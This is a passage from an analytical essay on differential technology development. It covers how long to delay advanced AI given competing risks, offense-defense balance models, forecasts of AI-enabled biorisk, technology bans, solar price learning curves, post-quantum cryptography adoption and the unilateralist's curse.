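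Halving the hazard from 0.2% to 0.1% raises the chance of survival from 90% to 93% even if AI still arrives after 33 years. Delaying AI until year 46 adds only about half a percentage point, so most of the benefit comes directly from the protection. At higher hazards, protection can also change whether it is worth waiting. Halving a hazard of 2% makes a wait of nearly four years worthwhile, where previously there was no reason to wait.

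Safety technologies for AI reduce the step risk, so they shorten the best wait, whereas better defences against other dangers let people wait longer. If AI safety technologies halved *s*(*t*) at every date and the background hazard stayed at 0.2%, the best wait would fall from 33 years to about 19.

A defence reduces the harm of delaying advanced AI only if people can have it without advanced AI. A vaccine platform that works with today's tools protects people throughout the delay, but a vaccine that only a superintelligence could design would arrive after the dangerous step of building one. Bostrom similarly argues that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, they could wait fifty years for safer AI with fewer deaths than ten years of waiting would cause today.

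### Which dangers count while people wait

The answer depends heavily on which risks *h* includes. McAleese counted only existential risks, mostly using Ord's estimates from *The Precipice*. He estimated the total state risk at about 0.003% a year. For AI, he guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research on aligning AI with human goals would lower this by about one percentage point. That yearly reduction is about 300 times the annual state risk. He concluded that if there were no other dangers, humanity could delay superintelligence by a thousand years without accumulating much state risk.

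But other new technologies also bring step risks, which McAleese put at about 8% for the century. A superintelligence that arrived first might help humanity through those later steps, which is an argument for building it early, though people would then have less time to make it safe. McAleese saw differential technology development as a way around this problem, because slowing the other dangerous technologies too would let humanity delay AI without having to face them first.

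His own numbers make the case for delay stronger than he suggested. Even if the whole 8% fell within a single decade, the hazard would be only about 0.8% a year. One percentage point of safety progress raises the chance of a good transition by a proportional 2% at first, and by about 1% near the end of the fifty years.

The rate of safety progress is a guess, and this is the calculation's weak point. McAleese considered an estimate within a factor of ten good enough. It is good enough for the comparison with state risk, but if safety progress were a tenth as fast as guessed, waiting would gain only 0.2% a year at first and would be a mistake during such a dangerous decade.

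Bostrom instead considers the interests of people alive now, so his background hazard includes ordinary deaths from disease and old age. He sets it at 2.5% a year, which corresponds to an average of forty more years of life. With the step risk from the table, his formula gives an immediate launch. Including these deaths explains much of why he favours a fairly early superintelligence. Somebody concerned only with human extinction could accept the same facts about AI and prefer to wait for decades.

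### Where the simple model can fail

Advanced AI might arrive safely and still leave other dangers in place. McAleese argues that an aligned superintelligence would by definition be powerful enough to remove them, but its owners might use it for something else, or rival states might have systems of their own. If AI removes only part of the background hazard, only that part counts against waiting. If the hazard is 0.2% a year and AI would end half of it, the best wait is about 46 years. This is the same as in the case with better protection, but the future afterwards would be more dangerous.

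Delay may also do little for safety. If *s*(*t*) stays flat, waiting only adds background risk, and *s*(*t*) could even rise. McAleese worries about a "hardware overhang", in which computers keep improving during a delay until many poorly funded groups can afford to build a superintelligence. Bostrom adds that a badly designed pause might lead developers to work in secret or shift the work to less scrupulous ones.

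The best wait is longest when safety progresses at an intermediate rate. With a background hazard of 0.2% and a starting step risk of 20%, it falls to about 18 years if the decay rate in the formula is 0.01 instead of 0.05, because each year of waiting reduces the step risk only slightly. It falls to about 8 years if the rate is 0.5, because nearly all the safety work is soon done. Bostrom found the same pattern in his own model.

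Bostrom also expects a burst of progress once researchers have the system that matters, followed by a slowdown as the easier problems run out. Before then, they must work on weaker systems and guess which results will carry over. Afterward, they can test the system directly and use its abilities to help with the safety work. In many of his cases, the best plan was to pause for months or a few years between building the system and fully releasing it. A year of delay at that stage may therefore be worth much more than a year of delay now.

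The hazards may also affect each other. Bostrom warns that AI systems short of superintelligence could spread the ability to make bioweapons or help start a major war, which would raise *h* as the step approaches. McAleese points out that a war unlikely to destroy humanity could still wreck the cooperation needed for safe AI, which would raise *s*(*t*) as well.

This matters for protective AI applications because some of the work on them may also speed up general AI capability. Suppose a project halves the background hazard from 0.2% to 0.1% a year but brings advanced AI forward from year 33 to year 10. According to the table, the chance of survival falls from 90% to 87%, so the project makes people less safe even though the protection works. If the project brings AI forward only to year 20, survival rises slightly, to 90.8%. A narrow system that gives the same protection without changing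 the date of advanced AI would raise survival to 93%.

### Limiting the pace when nobody knows the risk

The model treats the risk as known, but people may learn how dangerous a technology is only by using it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by doing from learning by waiting. Developers learn by doing when they scale up a system and see what it does at that scale, though they may be unable to undo the harm. They may also learn by waiting, because some side effects take time to appear, but this delays the benefits. If most of the important lessons come from scaling up, a complete halt would do little to lower *s*(*t*).

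Koh and Sanguanmoo ask how a regulator should handle a company that knows more than the regulator and has more to gain, or less to lose, than society from taking risks. They propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company can scale up its technology in each period. As evidence comes in, the regulator raises the cap to the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself.

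This speed limit provably gives the best guaranteed result, whatever the company privately learns and however strongly it favours risk within the limits of the model. The limit stops a company that wants to go too fast. A company that chooses to go slower than the limit has a reason to be cautious, and society benefits from that caution too because it is less willing to gamble than the company. When the technology has finitely many possible levels, the speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to replace later.

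A slower pace can also allow more time to develop protection. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model so that a dangerous technology can become safe over time, as institutions adapt or researchers develop measures such as vaccines. They assume that making the technology safe is no easier, and may be harder, once it operates on a large scale. A speed limit is still the best policy in that version, with the cap adjusted to account for protective work. The proof doesn't determine where the cap should be, and a regulator who badly misjudges the danger could set it far too high or too low.

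They use the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments to show how hard the timing is. In hindsight they consider the letter premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and developers had learned a great deal by continuing. That is some evidence for learning by doing. However, a risk that turned out well may still have been a bad one to take, and the signatories had to judge it without knowing the outcome.

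## Judging in advance whether a technology will protect or endanger

Changing the order in which technologies arrive requires forecasting early whether each one will raise or lower risk overall. As Bostrom put it in 2019, "We can invent but we cannot un-invent," so a funder who mistakes a dangerous technology for a protective one may be unable to undo the mistake.

In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied the social control of technology, described the difficulty now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can still steer it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

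Early refrigerators, for example, used ammonia, which is poisonous, and Nielsen describes the switch to CFCs as a case of the market reducing a risk to consumers. Someone listing protective technologies at the time of the switch could reasonably have included CFCs, which later turned out to damage the ozone layer.

Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but neglect the rest of Collingridge's work, much of it about how to act without good foresight. Collingridge recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that tolerate mistakes, and managing how entrenched each becomes. For example, a system of many small units is easier to change than a few very large ones that rely on specialised infrastructure. People who follow this advice need less foresight, but only where they can still correct their mistakes.

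### Nielsen's five examples

People often shorten differential technology development to "work on defensive technologies in preference to offensive ones". Nielsen argued in 2024 that this is harder than it sounds because particular technologies are difficult to classify, and he gave five examples. Many well-informed people he spoke to about such cases thought the answer was obvious, but they disagreed about what it was.

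A second-strike nuclear force is one that could survive an attack and retaliate. It enables a country to devastate another, but its purpose is to deter anyone from using nuclear weapons. Nielsen thinks the balance between the danger and the protection may depend on the country's institutions, its doctrine on the use of force, its relations with the other side and how easily it could use the same weapons to strike first.

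Reagan's proposed missile shield worried analysts because the United States also had missiles. Nielsen adds that the Soviet Union might have responded to the prospect of a shield with some poorly conceived action. The same shield would be much less worrying in a country with no long-range weapons.

Supporters hope brain-computer interfaces will amplify human thinking, but a company or government could use them to influence or even dominate the people who wear them. Nielsen expects the outcome to depend on choices made during development, such as who owns the devices, whether open-source versions exist and how secure they are.

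Even vaccines, which Nielsen thinks are protective on the whole, could be misused. A government could withhold a vaccine from a group it wanted to harm, or immunise its own side before releasing a disease. He mentions historical claims that invaders deliberately spread smallpox among native populations while relying on their own immunity.

Nielsen's last example is geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate, for instance to offset global warming. Many people regard it as a possible protection, but Nielsen presents Bostrom as having treated it as obviously dangerous. Bostrom actually advised only against forms that would "empower random individuals to unilaterally make drastic alterations" to the climate, so his objection was to who could use the technology. Other objections apply no matter who controls it. The climate scientist Alan Robock has warned that geoengineering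 might disrupt the Indian monsoon, a risk that would remain even if a treaty governed its use.

According to the essay *Beyond defensive technology*, defensive technologies preserve the status quo, so their value depends on what they preserve. Research that makes AI models harder to manipulate is a standard part of AI safety, but it would also help a dictator stop dissidents from tricking his censorship software. Better bunkers could make a government more willing to start a war.

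Even a real shift towards defence can leave countries worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small army is then enough to deter an attack. When attackers have a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quick and relatively cheap. States do worst in between, where deterrence requires heavy spending and any war is large. A defensive technology would therefore do harm if it moved the world from a large attacking advantage to this middle range.

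Nielsen calls this ambiguity a major problem because funders increasingly pay for work labeled differential development. He asks whether the idea is "well enough defined to be a useful category" and reaches no firm answer. He accepts that the classification is often clear for existing technologies, but the category was introduced to guide long-run decisions about new ones. He also sees the appeal of giving up on long-range foresight and instead responding to problems as they become imminent, but that would be a poor policy wherever a protection takes longer to develop than the danger takes to spread.

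His examples seem to me a stronger argument against labelling whole technologies than against judging particular projects. A funder usually pays for a particular vaccine rather than for vaccines in general, and it can require wide access as a condition of the grant. But such conditions bind only the first owner, and others may copy a published design, so the funder also has to consider what the likely copiers would do with it.

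### When foresight works

Inventors are not reliable judges of their own work. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he replied that it would make war impossible. Sandberg, who tells this story, also describes how people whose job was to spot military uses missed one. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military or economic value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in developing the stealth bomber.

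Sandberg nevertheless thinks useful foresight is sometimes possible, for example when the risk follows from a defining feature of the technology. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, so people could tell long before anyone built a nuclear bomb that it would be more destructive than a conventional one. Likewise, research that makes a dangerous virus more transmissible clearly carries a risk of accident and misuse.

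People may be able to tell from a technology's defining feature how bad it could be, but not whether anyone can build it. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the nucleus, had dismissed getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Bostrom recounts that this annoyed Szilard so much that he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Ufimtsev's case also shows that people can miss a risk even when it follows fairly directly from what the technology does.

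Foresight is also easier when progress is incremental, because people can extrapolate from earlier versions. Sandberg's examples include language models, which would foreseeably enable new scams as they improved, and the falling cost of reading DNA, which suggests that keeping one's genome private will become nearly impossible. Such trends are a better guide to whether a misuse will become easy than to how much harm it will do.

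Finally, a technology may spread slowly or unevenly enough for people to observe its effects and respond, as happened with car safety. This lets them learn from harm while it is still limited, and it eases the Collingridge dilemma by lengthening the period when they have both some knowledge and some control. This approach would not have helped with a virus that spread around the world in a few months.

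General-purpose technologies are the hardest case for Sandberg, because many of their effects are indirect. People still dispute whether encryption does more good than harm, decades after it became common. General AI capability partly meets the condition of incremental progress, so forecasters can extrapolate what a model will be able to do, but not which of its many uses will have the largest effect.

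### How the balance changes as both sides invest

Some technologies help both attackers and defenders. A program that finds flaws in software, for example, can be used to repair them or to exploit them. In 2002 Bostrom treated developments that help both sides equally as neutral for security. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, showed that such developments may not be neutral, because their effect can depend on how much of the technology both sides already have.

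Researchers commonly express the offense-defense balance as a ratio of costs. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If the ratio were always three to one, doubling both budgets would not change the outcome. But Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that the ratio may change as the defender spends more.

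One of their models concerns zero days, which are software flaws that attackers know about and defenders do not. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, and each unit of effort finds one of them on average. The attacker puts in effort *A*, the defender puts in effort *D*, and they find flaws independently of each other. As long as neither side's effort exceeds *N*, the expected number of zero days is

*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*.

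The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the fraction is the chance that the defender has missed a given flaw. The results below are for ten flaws and equal effort on both sides.

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender has missed | Expected zero days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

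A better flaw-finding tool that raised both sides from 2 to 5 would therefore help attackers, and a further improvement from 5 to 10 would help defenders. The two sides mostly find different flaws at low levels of effort, but at high levels the defender has found nearly all of them, leaving few for the attacker to find alone. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of invasions. They suggest that France might have fared better in 1940 if both sides had spent twice as much, because cost seems to have been a significant reason the Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border.

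The pattern depends on the defender being able to cover every point of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence can do this, since interceptors would get in each other's way long before there were enough to leave no gaps. More investment on both sides then helps the attacker. If each interceptor stops its missile 80% of the time and every missile that gets through hits, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce two hits on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce twenty.

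The software model also makes some assumptions that favour the defender. It assumes that no new flaws appear during the period and that a flaw stops counting as soon as the defender finds it, although in practice somebody still has to fix it. On the other hand, different automated tools may overlap more in the flaws they find than different human experts do, and Garfinkel and Dafoe showed that this overlap would help the defender.

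The most doubtful assumption may be that defenders keep up with attackers. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that leading technology companies will probably invest in better defences, but many other organisations may not. In the ten-flaw example, an attacker at 8 facing a defender still at 2 can expect 6.4 zero days, four times as many as when both are at 8. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives one reason why defenders may lag. Operators of critical systems need reliable tools but have no standard way to check the quality of AI tools, while attackers face no such constraint. The same tool could therefore protect a large software company while endangering a small hospital.

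*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) reaches a nearly opposite result about the direction of change. In its model, part of what attackers gain from AI comes from eroding the defender's AI, and this part grows as the defender invests more. A defender who starts with the advantage may therefore lose some of it as spending rises. The results differ because the other model assumes a fixed stock of flaws that a defender can exhaust, while this one assumes that attackers can wear the defence down. Real cybersecurity involves both, so neither model settles how a new tool will affect it. The 2026 result also concerns the value of an extra unit of investment to each side, so total security may still improve while the defender's advantage shrinks.

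*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that asking which side has the advantage is probably not very useful, since the aim is to push the balance further towards defence either way. That seems right for choosing between policies. But a funder considering a tool that both sides can use still has to estimate which side will gain more from it. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, that requires finding out how much the defenders have already covered.

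### How well forecasts have done

Researchers can now compare some forecasts about dangerous and protective technologies with what happened. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 forecasts from the 2022 tournament that supplied Clancy's estimates of extinction risk. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that forecasters underestimated some advances and overestimated others. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI did reach that level by then. Forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Machines removed about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

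Thirty-eight questions are too few to establish a general bias. But if forecasters tend to expect general AI capability too late and protective technologies too early, they will tend to underestimate how long people remain unprotected. The institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and views about long-term risk, which weakens one reason for trusting the superforecasters' much lower estimates of extinction risk.

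Forecasts about AI and biological weapons bear more directly on dual use. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 top forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing over 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

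The experts thought safeguards could remove most of the risk added by AI. They put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from evading their models' restrictions and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Funders need estimates of this kind, but checking them against events would take a very long time. A yearly risk of 0.3% means about one such epidemic in 330 years, and 1.5% means one in about 67, so a few years without one would be consistent with either.

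An experiment can test at least one of the steps in between. According to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether the model would help a beginner in a real laboratory. The non-profit Active Site therefore ran a trial in the summer of 2025, giving 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group had only the internet, and the other also had AI models, some without their biological safeguards.

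Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
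| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two actual results was not statistically significant. But novices with AI seemed somewhat more likely to get through the intermediate steps, so the trial doesn't show that AI was useless to them. It also tested models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have come out since.

In 2025, forecasters expected success on a written test too late and success in the laboratory too early. Someone who had relied on the test alone would have concluded that the yearly risk of an epidemic had risen fivefold. After learning the trial's results, the forecasters in the second survey lowered their median estimate for 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their views moved closer together. This suggests that people who disagree about a dual-use technology can learn from the same experiment.

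### What a defensible judgement needs

A judgement is easiest to defend when the technology acts directly on the danger, as a program that screens DNA orders does. A brain-computer interface, by contrast, reduces the risk from AI only if it improves thinking, the improvement lets people keep up with machines, and nobody uses the device to control its wearer. Even if each of these conditions independently had a 70% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all three would be only about a third.

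Several evaluators will usually do better than one. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, although it did not clearly beat extending current trends. The evaluators should also come from different backgrounds. A panel of only virologists would have predicted 40% in the Active Site trial, and adding more virologists would probably not have helped.

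Groups assessing a technology also need to compare their estimates before any of them acts. The risk that one overconfident group will go ahead, which Sandberg calls the "unilateralist's curse", grows with the number of groups. If ten laboratories can each release a dangerous method, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe, the chance that at least one releases it is about 65%. Pooling their estimates first would make this much less likely, provided that they all respect the result.

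Any such judgement will also go out of date. A flaw-finding tool may begin to favour defenders once enough of them use it, and a substitute may prove dangerous itself, as CFCs did. This is a reason to re-evaluate technologies regularly, as Nielsen advises. He wonders whether prediction markets could help. Reviews are more likely to change a decision if people agree beforehand on what would change their minds. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to state, before they saw the trial's results, how different outcomes would alter their estimates of the risk. A funder could do the same when awarding a grant, and pay in stages so that it can still stop the project if the results are bad.

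## How the timing of technologies can be changed

A funder who judges that a technology will protect people still needs a way to make it arrive before the danger. Governments can delay a dangerous technology by banning it, refusing to fund it, keeping it secret or controlling the materials it requires. They can speed up the protective one by paying for research, buying early versions, agreeing on standards or offering prizes. Private funders can do some of this too.

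### When bans hold

Sandberg finds that bans hold best when the technology needs large, visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one body can make and enforce the decision.

Nuclear weapons meet the infrastructure condition. Governments could not keep the basic science secret, but making a bomb takes difficult engineering, so they could restrict the raw materials, processes and key components. By contrast, the US government largely failed to limit the spread of strong encryption software through export controls in the 1990s, because people can copy code anywhere.

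Weak demand seems to explain the success of the bans on human reproductive cloning, which most countries adopted after the birth of Dolly the sheep. Demand for recreational drugs is strong, and decades of enforcement haven't stopped people from making and using them. But the drug bans did drastically reduce scientific research on the drugs. Sandberg expects bans to affect research and business more than illegal use, because researchers usually work openly and depend on grants, and companies avoid lawsuits. A ban on a dangerous line of biological research might therefore stop the most careful laboratories first, including some that would have worked on protection.

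A 2006 US law on online gambling used something close to a single point of enforcement. It stopped American banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites, rather than targeting the gambling itself. Some people got around it, but according to Sandberg it kept a market aimed at Americans from growing.

Limits on funding are weaker when researchers can find other sponsors. In 1996 Congress stopped federal funding for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos, which excluded most work on embryonic stem cells from federal support. Private funders kept funding this work, and some states paid for it to keep it from moving abroad.

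Secrecy has sometimes worked well. Since 1952, a US law has let the government impose secrecy orders on patents that could harm national security. The government has used these orders for laser isotope separation, the uranium-enrichment method that Bostrom did not want people to pursue. Sandberg reports that the orders seem to have kept inventions out of the public domain, and that people built less on those inventions even after the government lifted the orders.

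States have occasionally banned a weapon before it became useful. A 1977 convention prohibits hostile modification of the weather, and a 1995 protocol prohibits lasers designed to blind people. The Red Cross welcomed the protocol as the first ban since 1868 on a weapon not yet on the battlefield. However, interest in blinding lasers appears to have been low, and the cloud seeding tried during the Vietnam War was unreliable, so these cases are weak evidence that a ban would hold for a weapon that armies badly wanted.

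Biological weapons are harder to control. The treaty against chemical weapons has a fairly effective enforcement organisation, but the one against biological weapons has none, and compliance relies heavily on a strong taboo. A small laboratory is also much harder to spot than a uranium plant. Sandberg predicts that somebody will eventually develop deadly technologies of this "lightweight" kind despite any ban, in which case the only benefit of delay is that it gives other people time to prepare.

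### How solar power became cheap

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably brought the atomic bomb and the moon landing forward by at least a decade. Sandberg considers both poor models, because each took a noticeable part of a superpower's budget during an arms race. Solar power is a more useful example. Its supporters explicitly wanted a substitute for fossil fuels, at first because they worried the fuels would run out and later because of pollution and climate change.

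The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the cumulative volume shipped. The price is roughly proportional to *V*^(−0.32), where *V* is the cumulative volume. Ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase in volume, therefore cut the price by 89%.

Because the price depends on cumulative volume rather than the date, early purchases can make a product cheap sooner. Suppose cumulative volume doubles every three years, and a government buys as many extra modules as the world has made so far. The price immediately falls by 20%, three years ahead of schedule. If the government then stops buying and later sales are no higher than they would have been anyway, this lead shrinks to about six months after nine years. But cheaper modules normally sell better, so a temporary subsidy can have a lasting effect.

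It is hard to tell how much of the fall in solar prices came from policy. A module bought with a subsidy adds as much to cumulative volume as one bought without, and while higher sales lower prices, lower prices also increase sales. Policy probably mattered most at the start, when clean energy was too expensive to compete. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, credits subsidies and investment with sustaining renewable energy during those years. He adds that the Apollo programme provided an early market for renewable energy and integrated circuits. Once solar power could compete on price, ordinary buyers could support more of the growth.

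Sandberg doesn't estimate how much policy contributes. He lists several causes within industry, such as standardisation, specialisation and workers' growing experience, and notes that survivorship bias may play a part, because the technologies people study tend to be those that succeeded. A funder can't assume that any given protective technology will get 20% cheaper each time its volume doubles.

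Sandberg also observes that the first studies of a new area often yield the most knowledge, while later ones must be larger to find anything new. He therefore expects speeding up to work best for technologies that are simple or little studied. He thinks unglamorous work is often a good sign.

### Encryption ready before the quantum computer

Post-quantum cryptography is a clearer case of a protection arriving before the danger. A powerful enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the public-key methods used across the internet. NIST, the US standards agency, ran an open competition from 2016 to 2024 to find replacements (Goldberg and Voci, *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone*). It published three standards in 2024, and in *Post-quantum cryptography* it urges organisations to start using them now. Nobody yet has a quantum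 computer that can break the old methods, but *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports that companies such as Microsoft have warned that one could appear within five years.

Adoption has been quick in some places. Cloudflare (2025), a company that carries traffic for many websites, announced in late October that most human traffic with its network used post-quantum encryption. By mid-2026, over two-thirds of browser traffic to Cloudflare did. But these figures cover only the connection between the browser and Cloudflare. Cloudflare makes a separate connection to the website's own server, and that connection may use a different encryption method (GeekRadar, *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests*, 2026).

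According to Ivezic's *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (2026), the research organisation MITRE found that post-quantum key exchange is already shipping in products, but that post-quantum digital signatures, which let a computer check who it is dealing with, are further behind.

The delay matters less for signatures, because nobody can forge one this way until the quantum computer exists. But an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them later. Suppose a hospital sent a medical record with the old encryption in 2024 and needs to keep it private for ten years. If somebody recorded the message and a suitable quantum computer arrives in 2031, that person can decrypt the record three years too soon, even though NIST published the new standards long before then.

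Common standards have helped speed up deployment. Goldberg and Voci of Cloudflare report that developers of the main protocol for secure web connections settled on one method and that deployment followed quickly. Vendors using IPsec, another security protocol, had no common standard, so they shipped methods that didn't work with each other's products. This delayed deployment by years.

Governments are now using deadlines and their purchasing power to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography. An executive order of June 2026 requires US federal agencies to move their most sensitive systems to post-quantum encryption by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. It also calls for rules requiring many contractors to comply by the end of 2030. Goldberg and Voci expect hospitals, banks and small businesses to end up with the same products. NIST (2026) published its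 final transition report in October. According to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), the agency will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at all approved key sizes after 2030.

President Trump also signed an order to speed up quantum computing itself, which could use up some of the time gained.

AI may be further reducing the time left to adopt post-quantum cryptography. On 3 December 2026, Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for completing the change from 2029 to 2027, citing AI-accelerated research. Two days earlier, in *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026), the company had responded to new mathematics from Anthropic, an AI developer, on the lattice problems behind post-quantum cryptography. It explained that the attacks would need quantum computers that don't exist and would take longer than the life of the galaxy. The standards still hold, but later attacks may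 be more effective. Goldberg and Voci recommend building systems in which engineers can replace an algorithm by changing a setting, which seems wise for any protection that could fail.

This case suited the strategy because mathematicians could design the new encryption without building a quantum computer, and nobody had to slow down quantum computing.

### Why one funder can be enough

Delaying a technology usually requires many people to hold back, but one person may be enough to speed it up. Until the late 1970s, only four governments seem to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided not to reveal it. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* believed that this secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they pieced together the mechanism and published it.

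*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this example to introduce the unilateralist's curse, the danger that one of many well-meaning actors will take a harmful step by mistake. The paper leaves open whether publishing the bomb's mechanism was a mistake. Thomas Austin made a clearer mistake in 1859, when he had a dozen or two European rabbits brought to Australia for hunting. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

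In the model, each actor estimates the value of a step with random error and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value of the step is −1, each actor has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it is beneficial, so the chance that at least one of *N* actors takes it is 1 − 0.84^*N*. The table compares this with a helpful step whose true value is +1.

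| Independent actors | Chance that someone takes the harmful step | Chance that someone takes the helpful step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 82% | Over 99.99% |

With four actors, a harmful technology has a 50% chance of going ahead, but someone will almost certainly fund a protective one. If all four had to agree before a protective project could start, as the parties to a treaty might, it would have only a 50% chance of starting. When many people can act independently, this is a strong reason to prefer speeding up protective technologies to slowing down harmful ones.

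In practice the advantage is probably smaller. Funders who read the same reports tend to make the same mistakes, so ten of them may count as only two or three independent judges. A single funder may also be able to start a project but not finish it. Post-quantum encryption, for example, works only if the computers at both ends use it.

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose that people be more cautious the more others there are who could act. In one version of their model, where a step is as likely to be good as bad, two actors do best if each acts only when its estimate of the step's value is above 0.54. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1. A laboratory deciding whether to publish a dangerous method could follow this rule without talking to the others, if it knew roughly how many there were.

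### Speeding up particular uses of AI

Forethought, a research organisation, recommends speeding up AI applications that reduce existential risk, such as tools for forecasting, negotiation and detecting pathogens. Its paper *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes four ways to do this.

One way to change a technology's timing is to supply data and tests for a particular task. Developers often lack good examples to train on, so a funder who wants AI to help people avoid bad decisions could collect known errors. A benchmark, a standard test of performance, gives developers a target, and automatic scoring can let a system learn through practice, as the Go program AlphaGo did by playing against itself. Forethought suggests that a prize for better benchmarks might sometimes achieve more than collecting the data directly.

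Funders can also make an existing model more useful by supporting post-training (further training after a model has learned from its initial data) and scaffolding (software around the model that, for instance, gives it tools or divides a job into steps). The next generation of models may make this work obsolete, but it can still be worthwhile if it helps during a critical period or if the improved system produces data for later systems.

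The third way is to give protective applications a large share of computing power early. Forethought wants to persuade AI companies and governments to do this because, as AI does more of the research, progress on an application will depend increasingly on how much computing power it gets.

Other barriers have little to do with AI. A tool may need a better interface or a trusted brand, or a public health agency may have to prepare before it can use the tool. Some users will want stronger privacy systems before they adopt it.

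Forethought thinks the most profitable applications might be brought forward by only weeks or months, but neglected ones by many months or even years. It doesn't expect anyone to bring an important application forward by decades. A small gain may be enough. Suppose a new model makes possible both a type of cyberattack and a defence against it. Attackers need four months to make use of the model, and defenders need nine. If preparation saves the defenders six months, the defence will be in place a month before the attack.

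In this example, the work shortens the delay between a model becoming capable and people using it for protection, but does not make the model arrive sooner. The same seems true of much of what Forethought recommends.

Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that speeding up an application will make much lasting difference. Companies may already be pursuing the best opportunities. If a funder pays for work that companies would have done anyway, they may do less of it, leaving the application roughly where it would have been. Automation may later make the same work so cheap that doing it early hardly mattered. New methods can also replace the whole approach, as deep learning did with earlier translation software.

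Its answer is to choose projects that companies have little reason to fund, or that AI will be slow to automate, such as those involving human input or biological experiments. It also recommends high-quality datasets, which may remain useful for several generations of models, over scaffolding built for one model. This makes sense, but projects that companies neglect may also have few willing users. For such projects, preparing institutions to adopt the tool may matter more than improving it.

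Speeding up an application could also speed up AI in general. Forethought thinks the effect would be very small for something like a negotiation tool, which is far from the core of AI research. The tool might attract investment to AI, but it might also draw talented people away from other AI work. Automating research in one field is riskier because the methods may carry over to others. In that case, Forethought would weigh the benefit of having the application earlier against having less time to prepare for more advanced AI.

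### Whether the order is already fixed

If technologies arrive in a fixed sequence, most of this effort is wasted. Von Neumann (1955), in *Can we survive technology?*, worried that even minor inventions in nuclear weapons could be decisive before anyone had time to devise countermeasures. But he did not think people could solve the problem by developing only the good technologies, because useful and harmful techniques "lie everywhere so close together" that nobody can separate them (quoted by Clancy). He expected any division of a field into useful and harmful subjects to last about a decade.

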